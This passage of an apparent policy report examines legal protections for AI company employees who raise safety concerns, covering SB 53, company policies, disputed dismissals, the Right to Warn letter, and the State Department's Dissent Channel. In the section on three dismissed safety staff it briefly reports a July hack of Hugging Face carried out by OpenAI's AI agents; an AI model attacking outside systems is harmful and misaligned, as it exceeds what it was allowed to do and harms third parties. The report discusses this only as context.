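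The monthly update requirement partly fills a gap in OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for updates on an AI Safety Concern. If a covered employee reports a catastrophic danger through the required process, OpenAI has to update her every month regardless of its policy. She still has no right to an answer to her argument, so a company could probably comply by telling her each month that the review was continuing, then that it had finished.

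The internal process accepts reports that the protection from reprisal may not cover. An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but to win a retaliation claim under section 1107.1 she needs "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is a stricter test. LawAI gives the example of an employee who reports anonymously in good faith and is then identified and punished. If she can't show reasonable cause, she has no claim under that section, even though she used the process correctly.

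#### What she has to prove

In a lawsuit, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her protected report was a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if she had never made the report.

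In many employment cases, the worker has to prove that the company's stated reason is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. California's general whistleblower law uses nearly the same two steps as SB 53, and in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) the state's Supreme Court held that a whistleblower suing under that law doesn't have to prove pretext. She can win even if the company had a genuine complaint about her, as long as her report also contributed to its decision and the company can't prove it would have done the same without the report.

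An engineer might report a catastrophic danger to her manager on Monday and be dismissed on Friday for copying a restricted file to a personal laptop, which she admits doing. If emails show that her manager was angry about the report and asked the security team to examine her computer, she may well establish that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence that it dismisses people for copying such files whether or not they have complained.

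She can ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, for example to keep her job. The court must consider whether the company's action would frighten other covered employees out of asserting their rights, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. But the order can't stop the company from disciplining or dismissing her for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim. In the example, the parties would probably spend the first hearing arguing about whether copying the file was related to that claim.

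An employee who sues and wins can recover damages, and the court can make the company pay reasonable legal fees. LawAI puts the fine for violating the state's whistleblower protections at up to $10,000, compared with a maximum of $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is too small to change a large frontier developer's behaviour, so deterrence depends on employees being willing to sue.

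### Federal law and reports made only inside the company

Federal law can leave employees unprotected because they told their employer first. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected violations of securities law to senior management, and the company dismissed him. He hadn't told the SEC, the financial markets regulator. He sued under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which offers whistleblowers double back pay.

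In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection from retaliation didn't cover Somers, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC and he had reported only internally. An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect internal reports at publicly traded companies, but a worker must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, and Somers hadn't.

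The ruling is about securities law, so it would affect an AI safety researcher only if her concern also involved something like misleading investors. It still creates a bad incentive. OpenAI strongly encourages staff to raise concerns internally, and most people do start there. But an employee who does so has no Dodd-Frank protection if the company dismisses her before she contacts the SEC, so a careful lawyer would tell her to report to the company and the SEC at the same time.

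The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give AI workers their own federal remedy and protect internal reports as well as reports to the government. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, including many people left out of SB 53. Employers would be forbidden to discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for a protected disclosure. The protection extends to "post-employment" conditions, so a former researcher could use it if her old employer tried to keep her from getting another job.

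In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

#### Would a federal AI law displace California's rules?

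Another bill could weaken California's existing protections. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four other members in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

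Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three areas, so the ban on retaliation would probably survive, but it could be weakened indirectly. Many of the violations an employee can report under SB 53 are breaches of its transparency and incident-reporting rules. If federal law replaced those rules, she could no longer report a breach of them, just as an Anthropic employee can't report a breach of a promise the company has removed from its RSP. She could still report a catastrophic danger, and California's general law would still protect her for reporting a breach of the federal rules.

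Trahan's office encouraged the view that the federal bill would replace California's rules. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that the office had said frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Trahan then changed her position, releasing an outline on 19 November that would keep state laws more protective than the federal bill. The full text of that version was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

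*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that, by early December, Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and Trahan might proceed without him. So California's whistleblower rules remained in force. They look fairly safe under Trahan's version, although somebody would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

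OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future AI systems, in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two months later, he said he had written a memo calling the company's security inadequate and had shared it with some directors after a security incident. By his account, OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him.

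He said OpenAI cited a leak as the reason. He had shared a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI thought it still contained confidential information about the company's planning. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

In both accounts, he shared something outside the company. They differ on whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a quieter employee for sharing it. His account of the exit conversation, if accurate, would be strong evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. But SB 53 didn't exist in 2024, and a memo about weak security didn't necessarily report a crime.

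Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. The timing is suspicious, but it can't establish whether she discriminated against him.

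#### Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Common Dreams, the company told *The Wall Street Journal* that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation into the July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was the groups' technical contact. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing.

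Balesni similarly says that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

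In the following week, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor how its models behave. They also warned that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. Representative Greg Casar suggested that the company was "firing whistleblowers" and said he would send it a demand for transparency.

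Agreeing with the letter doesn't settle the dispute. A company can support outside evaluation and still dismiss someone who shared too much with an evaluator. It can also support it publicly while resenting the employees who took it seriously.

#### Why the real reason is hard to prove

People who raise safety concerns often have to handle sensitive information. An engineer who says her company ignored a test result needs that result as evidence, and someone helping an outside evaluator has to decide what to send. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes mishandling restricted data, disclosing information to third parties without authorisation, and taking documents outside its IT system unless the law protects doing so. These rules are reasonable because a leak could expose users' data or help somebody steal a model. But raising a concern gives an employee more chances to break them, even by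 accident.

If a company wants to get rid of an employee who has raised a safety concern, it can search its records for a violation by her. Finding one doesn't prove that the violation was the reason for her dismissal. The best evidence would be how the company treated other people who did the same thing without complaining, but the company holds that evidence. It may also have a genuine reason to keep the details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting confidential material or using confidentiality as an excuse.

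Wang's case should be easier to settle than it looks from outside. An investigator should be able to tell from logs whether she opened the inbox after she stopped needing it, and from IT records whether she asked for her access to be removed. Korbak's case is harder because talking to METR was part of his job. The investigator would need his messages, OpenAI's instructions to him, and examples of what other staff had sent to evaluators without being punished.

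SB 53 would help them in court only if OpenAI dismissed them for a disclosure that the law protects. They worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees. If one of them had warned a manager about a specific catastrophic danger, and the warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway. METR is a private organisation and not one of the recipients named in the section, so even if OpenAI fired Korbak over his communication with METR, as he says, that alone might not give him a claim.

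A diplomat in a comparable dispute could ask the Inspector General to examine the department's records, while the former OpenAI employees would probably have to sue to see the company's records.

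## Reporting to boards, regulators and independent bodies

Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he dealt with METR, an organisation outside both the company and government. Two years earlier, a group of current and former AI company staff had asked for a protected way to take concerns to an outside organisation with the expertise to judge them. The group asked for much more than OpenAI or Anthropic has since agreed to.

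### The Right to Warn letter

The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, including all six who withheld their names. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

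The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will help current and former employees to raise concerns, through a verifiably anonymous process, with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
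3. It will support open criticism and let staff take concerns to the public as well as to those three recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers accepted conditions on the fourth principle: people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and staff should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, the signers wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. They didn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate. A company with a hotline might claim it already has an adequate process, but a hotline that reaches only the company's own staff is far from what the signers described.

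A company could call almost any unpublished test result a trade secret, so the third principle would offer little protection to an employee who wanted to tell the public about a failed test. She would have to rely on the fourth, which would require her to show that the company's own process had failed or was never adequate.

### The argument for warning outsiders

The signers argue that AI companies know things about the dangers of their models that outsiders don't, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have little legal obligation to share what they know. They say ordinary whistleblower law doesn't solve the problem, because it protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks come from legal conduct. They conclude that staff, who are among the few people who know about the dangers, need to be free to warn someone other than their employer.

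Companies know more than outsiders, but the gap is smaller than it was in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. But the company writes those summaries and can redact them to protect trade secrets or security, so only someone who has seen the full results can tell whether a summary is fair. An employee may not know everything relevant either, since an engineer who knows about a failed test may not know that another team has fixed the problem. Her warning should therefore go to someone who can ask the company for the rest of the evidence.

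The signers' complaint that companies had only weak duties to inform governments is also partly out of date. A frontier developer must now report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened. LawAI points out that the Act doesn't require companies to tell the office about a specific and substantial danger before it causes harm, so early warnings still depend largely on employees.

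The signers' description of whistleblower law was broadly true of California at the time, but not of every state. New York protects workers who report a danger to public health or safety, and LawAI says significant harm to even one person can be enough.

An employee who reports a legal activity to a regulator is only asking for a hearing, and the regulator can still conclude that she is wrong. A harder objection to such reports is that they ask the state to act on an employee's opinion, when legislators, not engineers, are supposed to decide which risks a company may take. But legislators can't decide whether to regulate a danger they have never heard of. California accepted a version of this reasoning when it protected some staff who report catastrophic dangers even if no law has been broken.

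Someone could accept all of this and still think staff shouldn't go to the public, because the argument shows only that staff need to reach someone competent who doesn't share the company's incentives.

#### Who would understand the warning?

Directors usually have other jobs and get most of their information from executives. Few could judge whether a test for biological-weapons risk was any good, but they can hire people who could. Under an April 2026 update, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The update doesn't give employees the right to start such a review, so the Trust would first have to learn that something was wrong. The signers doubted that special company governance structures would be enough.

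Regulators don't depend on the company's revenue, but they may know less about the technology than its directors do. LawAI thinks California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services need access to specialist expertise to evaluate reports about AI. An independent evaluation group would have that expertise but couldn't order anyone to act. These differences are a good reason to let staff contact more than one of these bodies.

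#### Trade secrets and security

Any outside recipient creates a risk of leaks. If an employee disclosed details of a training method, a competitor or a foreign government might obtain them. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, proposed a dedicated government hotline or office for AI disclosures, so that companies would know officials were handling their secrets securely. This is a reasonable answer if the office is secure, but a private evaluation group would still need its own confidentiality agreement with the company.

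Many warnings don't need to include secrets. A competitor learns very little from the statement that a company released a model without running a required test. Reporting is harder when the evidence itself is dangerous, such as a description of how to get a model to help with a biological weapon. An employee with such evidence should take it to a secure government office and keep it out of the newspapers, whatever rights she has.

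### How far the companies have met the four principles

OpenAI has made the most obvious progress on the first principle by dropping its non-disparagement requirement for departing staff. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law doesn't ban clauses against public criticism, and the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Meta was still enforcing one.

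The companies have met only part of the second. The quarterly updates that Anthropic's policy and SB 53 require may reach directors only after executives have dealt with a concern, and OpenAI's Compliance team decides which AI Safety Concerns go to the board's committee. Anonymous employees have no guaranteed way to give a director their own account of a concern before the company acts.

OpenAI leaves its staff free to contact regulators, but it doesn't offer to pass anonymous reports to them or provide any route to an independent organisation. Anthropic's RSP lists only executives and directors as recipients of reports.

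OpenAI's policy is furthest from the letter in its treatment of public criticism. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. An engineer who publishes an opinion without revealing anything confidential doesn't obviously break that rule. But OpenAI's specific promise about outside reports covers only reports to authorities, so she can't be sure that the company would protect her. OpenAI also makes no general promise to tolerate the publication of confidential information after other processes have failed. The policy's appendix for the European Union, where the law requires more, comes closest to the letter's fourth principle.

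### What counts as an outside authority

OpenAI tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority without notifying the company first, and that it will protect them from retaliation if they report in good faith. These assurances address the whistleblowers' 2024 complaint to the SEC.

OpenAI defines an outside authority broadly. It names Congress, the SEC, two federal employment agencies and any other government body that enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports. It also suggests the California Attorney General's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues", and does not limit this to the safety staff covered by California's SB 53. On paper, OpenAI's promise also protects contractors, whom the law leaves out.

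Everyone on OpenAI's list is part of a government. The table shows how this affects an employee who works on catastrophic risk and wants to report a danger that doesn't break the law.

| Recipient | OpenAI's policy (January 2026) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Included by name | Included |
| A member of Congress | Included by name | Unclear |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Included as a government body | Not included for a danger alone |
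| EU AI Office | Included as a government body | Not included |
| A private evaluator such as METR | Not included | Not included |
| A journalist | Not included, but EU law sometimes protects public disclosure | Not included |

SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, so it is unclear whether a report to a member of Congress is covered. LawAI and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* both raise this question. An employee would probably be safer going to the Attorney General first.

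Staff could talk to an outside evaluator embedded in the company as part of their jobs, but the evaluator is still a private party, and OpenAI's current rules would treat unauthorised disclosure to a third party as misconduct. To make the evaluator a real reporting route, the company would have to name the evaluator as a permitted recipient, set out what staff may show them, and promise not to punish anyone for using the route. Telling a special board committee isn't a leak, but the committee helps staff only if they can write to it without going through the people they are worried about.

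#### When European law protects going public

In its appendix for EU countries, OpenAI explains that the law may protect disclosure to the media or to civil society groups in limited circumstances, which include these:

- The employee has already reported the concern to the company or an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit.
- She reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
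- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that somebody may conceal or destroy the evidence.

The first is close to what the signers of the 2024 letter asked for. The second goes further, because it would let her go public without trying another channel first. But the appendix covers only possible breaches of EU law, so it doesn't help most of the signers if they were working in California. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

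### California's hotline

California's SB 53 lets covered employees report catastrophic dangers as well as violations to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which predates the Act.

The public can't obtain these reports through public-records requests, but the Attorney General may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. That list omits the employee's confidentiality, although the Act requires the Attorney General to protect it in published summaries. LawAI found no requirement that the hotline be anonymous or confidential. It is strange that the Act protects a company's trade secrets more explicitly than the name of an employee who makes a report.

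It is also unclear how the state could act on some reports. If an employee shows that a large developer has broken its own safety framework, the Attorney General can sue. But according to LawAI, if she reports a lawful but dangerous release, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the company change course. LawAI adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Officials could still warn the Governor or question the company, and a company might delay a release to avoid a public fight with the state.

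Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the Act places heavy demands on employees in return for protections that look inadequate on paper. They think the state could still make the protections work by how it interprets them. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized report on disclosures from covered employees, which should provide the first evidence of whether the protections work. Until then, the public has no official count of how many people have made these disclosures.

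### The EU's anonymous inbox

The EU AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, opened a whistleblowing channel specifically for AI on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool to Report AI Act Breaches*. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them.

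The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* works much like an anonymous company hotline and accepts reports in any official EU language. It is the closest anyone has come to the anonymous route to regulators that the 2024 signers wanted, though a government built it rather than a company. The Commission's separate complaint form for businesses that build on other companies' models requires them to identify themselves (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

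For more than eight months, the European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act offered anonymity without much legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect people from employer retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report. The Commission said the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation, would cover such reports from 2 August 2026, so a cautious employee had good reason to wait. The Commission's page for the tool gives no figures on reports or outcomes, so we can't tell how many people waited.

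The EU tool accepts reports that a company has violated the AI Act, so it suits reports of noncompliance better than dissent. An engineer in San Francisco who thinks a lawful release could cause a catastrophe would do better with California's hotline. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, though, so the EU tool is the better choice for a contractor who learns that her company has broken the AI Act.

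### Congress and the Kabul message

The Dissent Channel has no recipient outside the executive branch. The American Foreign Service Association thinks this is essential because diplomats who fear disclosure may not offer their best advice. In 2023 Congress challenged this restriction by demanding to see a message sent through the channel.

Diplomats at the US embassy in Kabul sent a dissent message to the State Department on 13 July 2021, about a month before the Taliban took the city. Press reports said that 23 officials signed it and that it warned of rapid Taliban gains and the collapse of the Afghan army. In March 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chairman Michael McCaul, issued a subpoena for the message and the department's reply. Secretary of State Antony Blinken refused at first. He said, in remarks reported by Government Executive (2023), that the rules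 allowed only senior department officials to see dissent messages, and that breaking that confidence could discourage future dissenters.

The department offered a summary instead. The original was four pages and the summary about one, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Threatens to Hold Blinken in Contempt* (2023). The officials who briefed the committee couldn't explain to its satisfaction what they had left out. McCaul threatened Blinken with contempt of Congress. On 17 May the department offered to let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, read the message with the signers' names removed, according to the committee's *McCaul Will View Dissent Cable, Demands All HFAC Members Have Access*.

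Blinken later agreed to let every member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee see the dissent cable. The committee's *McCaul Secures Access to Dissent Cable for All HFAC Members* calls this the first time Congress had received a Dissent Channel message.

These accounts come from the press office of a chairman who was attacking the administration, but his complaint about summaries was fair. After reading the original, he wrote that it conveyed the urgency of the warnings in a way the summary had not, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Presses State Department to Give All Committee Members Access*.

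In 1975, Congress asked to see a dissent memorandum that the diplomat Thomas Boyatt had written on US policy in Cyprus. The State Department cut the memorandum into pieces and mixed them with other documents, and Boyatt said the result disguised what he had written. AI company directors face the same problem if a complaint about executives reaches them only as a summary written by an executive.

#### Did access make diplomats less candid?

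Daniel Fried, a retired ambassador, argued against releasing the message to Congress. James Jeffrey, also a retired ambassador, replied in Just Security's *The State Department Should Provide Congress the Dissent Channel Cable* that the department should release it as an exception. He thought the possibility that Congress might eventually read their views would reassure dissenters and encourage the department to take dissent seriously. The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith* argued that the Kabul signers had never expected Congress to see their opinions and that Blinken had betrayed them.

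Access does not appear to have badly frightened diplomats, since they kept sending dissent messages afterwards. The war in Gaza began a few months later, and staff sent at least nine dissent messages in the months after 7 October 2023, according to New Lines Institute's *Inside the State Department's Israel Policymaking Process*. The channel's long-run average is almost nine a year on all subjects combined. By comparison, Mitchell Reiss, who once headed the office that runs the channel, said he hadn't seen any dissent memos in the first three years of the Iraq War, according to Truthout's *State Department Has Seen Historic Amount of Internal Dissent Over Gaza*.

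So the "profound chilling effect" the department had predicted didn't appear in the numbers, though there could still have been a smaller one. Gaza provoked unusually strong feelings, and diplomats might have sent even more messages if Congress had never seen the Kabul message. The Biden administration also encouraged dissent, and career staff praised it for doing so in Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023).

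The Gaza messages are also a weak test because somebody leaked several of them to the press, including one with 100 signatures. People who want the public to read their dissent won't worry much about Congress reading it. Congressional access is most likely to deter an officer who would criticise her ambassador frankly in private but not in front of politicians. She might send nothing or something blander, and counting messages can't detect the blander version. Researchers would have to compare messages from before and after 2023, and those remain secret.

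The terms of access also protected the Kabul signers fairly well. Members of Congress read the message without the names, almost two years after the diplomats sent it, and newspapers had already reported the main warnings. The Washington Examiner's *‘Embarrassing’ Afghan dissent cable showed warnings ignored by Biden administration* reports that committee members then described the contents in public, so the protection was far from complete. But with 23 signers, any one author is hard to identify. The officials who briefed the committee said that most dissent messages have only one or two signers, and removing the names would protect those people less.

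Diplomats may have more to fear from their own leaders than from Congress. In 2025, Puck's *Why Has the State Department Gone Silent on Gaza?* contrasted the resignations and leaked messages of the Biden years with the quiet after Trump returned to office. Congress had seen the Kabul message long before then, so its access to dissent messages is unlikely to explain the change. Earlier, when the department's leaders claimed that releasing Boyatt's memorandum would expose him to retribution, he answered, in a statement quoted by GW Law, that every Foreign Service officer knew any retribution would come from the State Department.

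## Whether dissent channels change decisions

For *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984), the journalist Kai Bird interviewed dozens of people about the first thirteen years of the State Department's Dissent Channel and found very few messages that had changed a policy. Bird reports that Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's office of Cypriot affairs, objected to Henry Kissinger's Cyprus policy in 1974. His dissent didn't change the policy, and he lost his post over it within days. He waited five months for a reply, which only acknowledged that his message had arrived. He became an ambassador after Kissinger left.

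But a dissenter can lose the argument and still achieve something. A dissent can have at least five effects:

- The organisation reverses the decision.
- It keeps the decision but carries it out differently, for example later or with an exception.
- The argument influences a later decision about the same problem.
- The message leaves a record of who warned whom, and when.
- The dissenter stays in the job instead of resigning.

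The last two don't require anyone in power to change their mind. Influence on later decisions is the hardest to prove, because by then many other people have usually made the same argument.

### How often diplomats use the channel

Diplomats sent more than 250 messages in the channel's first three decades, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). Everyone agrees that use peaked in 1977, President Jimmy Carter's first year in office, but three different counts exist for that year.

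| Period | Messages | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 28, 30 or 33 | Bird; The Foreign Service Journal; Berndt and Holzer |
| Carter's four years | 75 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| Twelve years of Reagan and the elder Bush | 84 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| 1983 | 5 | Bird |
| 2000 | 2 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| 2001 | 11 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| 2002 | 1 | The Foreign Service Journal |
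| 2008 | 1 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| 2010 | 14 | The Foreign Service Journal |

Use probably rose again after 2010. Berndt and Holzer's 404 messages appear to cover the years up to 2017. Subtracting the 250 from the first three decades and the 61 that the Journal counts for 2001 to 2010 leaves about 90 for the next seven years, or 13 a year, about twice the rate of the previous decade. The estimate is rough because 250 is a minimum and the two sources differ even on 1977.

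One officer may account for a good part of the 1977 peak in dissents, which people usually credit to Carter's openness to dissent. By Bird's account, Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne, filed as many as a dozen that year, which would be more than a third of the total on any of the three counts. Purcell thought that Communists had less influence over Australian unions than his embassy believed. The embassy disowned his annual report and then stopped forwarding his work, so he sent it through the Dissent Channel.

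About 50 of the first 200 messages dealt with general topics such as housing allowances. The department excluded such topics in 1998, so a fall in the number of messages can reflect the narrower rule as well as less disagreement about foreign policy.

People inside the State Department disagreed about why few officers used the dissent channel in the 1980s. Alfred Atherton, then Director General of the Foreign Service, told Bird the decline might represent "the success of the system", because officers could express alternative views in ordinary policy papers. John Reinertson, who had just finished a term as chair of the Open Forum, attributed it to fear. Many officers told Bird they were afraid to use the channel.

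Both explanations could be right, for different embassies. As an ambassador, Boyatt cleared cables he disagreed with and added a paragraph giving his own view, so his staff had little need of a special channel. An officer working for a vindictive ambassador might badly need the channel but not dare to use it. Neither embassy would send any dissents. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many officers had serious disagreements that were never heard, and nobody collects that information.

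Even insiders don't reliably remember whether the dissent channel was used. Mitchell Reiss recalled no dissent memos from the first three years of the Iraq War, but the Congressional Research Service names four Foreign Service officers who used the channel to oppose Iraq policy in 2003 and 2004.

### Small requests that worked

The clearest successes are minor. An officer in Panama warned that the Pan-American Highway was so dangerous for American travellers that the government should put up warning signs, and the signs went up.

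Bird also describes a dissent from Geneva in the early 1980s. Gregory Newell, the Assistant Secretary responsible for the United Nations, had ordered US delegations to vote against all new UN spending. An officer there pointed out that the delegations would have to oppose even a study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, which the Reagan administration would have welcomed. Newell objected strongly to the dissent, but another Assistant Secretary, Elliott Abrams, supported it, and the dispute went to the Deputy Secretary twice. The department kept Newell's rule but allowed the US ambassador to the UN to make exceptions.

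This is good evidence that a dissent changed how the department carried out a policy. The exception dealt with the problem the officer had raised, and Bird could name the officials who argued over it. The officer had an ally of the same rank as his opponent. The officer got less than he asked for, which was to let the delegations themselves decide how to vote.

Another dissent nearly reversed a decision. During the Carter administration, junior officers at the US mission to the UN objected to a vote to have Cambodia represented by the Khmer Rouge, which had killed vast numbers of Cambodians. Their senior colleague Donald McHenry disagreed with them but thought the argument deserved a serious debate, and he helped them redraft their dissent. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance changed his mind after reading it, but returned to his original position under pressure from the department's East Asia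 specialists.

Vance clearly read the message and took it seriously, so the channel worked as the department had promised, but the message had no effect on the vote.

### From Bosnia to Gaza

The best-known dissents opposed major policies, usually ones a president had already committed to. The public learned of most of these dissents through leaks.

In 1992, diplomats sent a message through the State Department's Dissent Channel criticising the US failure to act over the killing in Bosnia. The Congressional Research Service calls it the one message that appeared to affect policy, and says people have credited it with helping to bring about the Dayton Accords, which ended the war in 1995.

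That causal claim is weak, partly because three years separated the message from the agreement. In the last few months before Dayton, Bosnian Serb forces massacred thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica, NATO bombed the Serb forces, and a Croatian offensive drove them back. Those events could explain the change in US policy on their own. The dissent may have persuaded some officials early and prepared them to argue for intervention when the chance came, but showing that would require notes or testimony from the people who made the decisions.

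In June 2016, 51 US diplomats used the dissent channel to call for limited air strikes on Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, to push it into serious negotiations. President Barack Obama didn't order the strikes. The Congressional Research Service listed the message among the channel's failures on 7 April 2017, the same day that US missiles hit a Syrian air base. The message probably didn't influence that attack. Obama had left office, and President Donald Trump was responding to a chemical attack a few days earlier. He ordered a single strike rather than the campaign the diplomats had wanted.

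The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the January 2017 dissent against the travel ban moved the administration, even though roughly 1,000 staff signed it. Trump did replace the ban in March with a somewhat narrower one, but federal judges had already blocked the first version, which is enough to explain the change.

The Service also notes that the leaked Syria and travel ban messages contributed to a wider political debate about both policies. That effect came from publicity, which the department had designed the channel to avoid.

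**Kabul.** The message of 13 July 2021 warned of the Taliban's advance and urged the department to begin evacuation flights by 1 August, according to press reports. The next day, the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States. It must have been planning them already, so the message can't have prompted the announcement, though it may have affected how fast officials worked afterwards. A month later the Taliban took Kabul and the evacuation became chaotic.

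Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told senators that year that he had factored what he read and heard "into my thinking and into my actions", as Berndt and Holzer quote him. He may well have done so, but in the quotation he doesn't identify anything he did differently, and a Secretary criticized for ignoring a warning has good reason to say he considered it.

After October 2023, staff sent messages urging the Biden administration to press for de-escalation of Israel's offensive in Gaza. More than 400 political appointees and career employees across the government also signed an anonymous open letter calling for a ceasefire, according to Government Executive. The administration continued to arm Israel, though it held back one shipment of heavy bombs in May 2024. By then voters, members of Congress and other governments were also pressuring it, so it is impossible to say how much the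 staff contributed.

The administration handled these dissenters comparatively well. Eric Rubin, a former president of the diplomats' association, said in late 2023 that the channel was healthier than at any time in his 38-year career. Holzer praised the discussions that staff had organised within the department. Both were describing how well leaders listened, which is some comfort to dissenters but is little evidence of what US policy would be.

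In 2025, hundreds of diplomats protested to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), arguing that it would leave openings for China and Russia (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Diplomats in Dissent Cable to Rubio Protest USAID Dismantling*). Rubio folded the agency into the State Department anyway. One signer said they had been afraid of losing their jobs, "and then we did anyway" (Murphy, 2025, *AFSA Honors RIFed AID Staff for Constructive Dissent*). Another had expected budget cuts but also a dialogue, which never took place.

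The signers could not rely on an official record either. The Foreign Service Journal's (2026) coverage of an award for the message includes a complaint that the Secretary had publicly denied the message existed.

### Rare effects or delayed ones?

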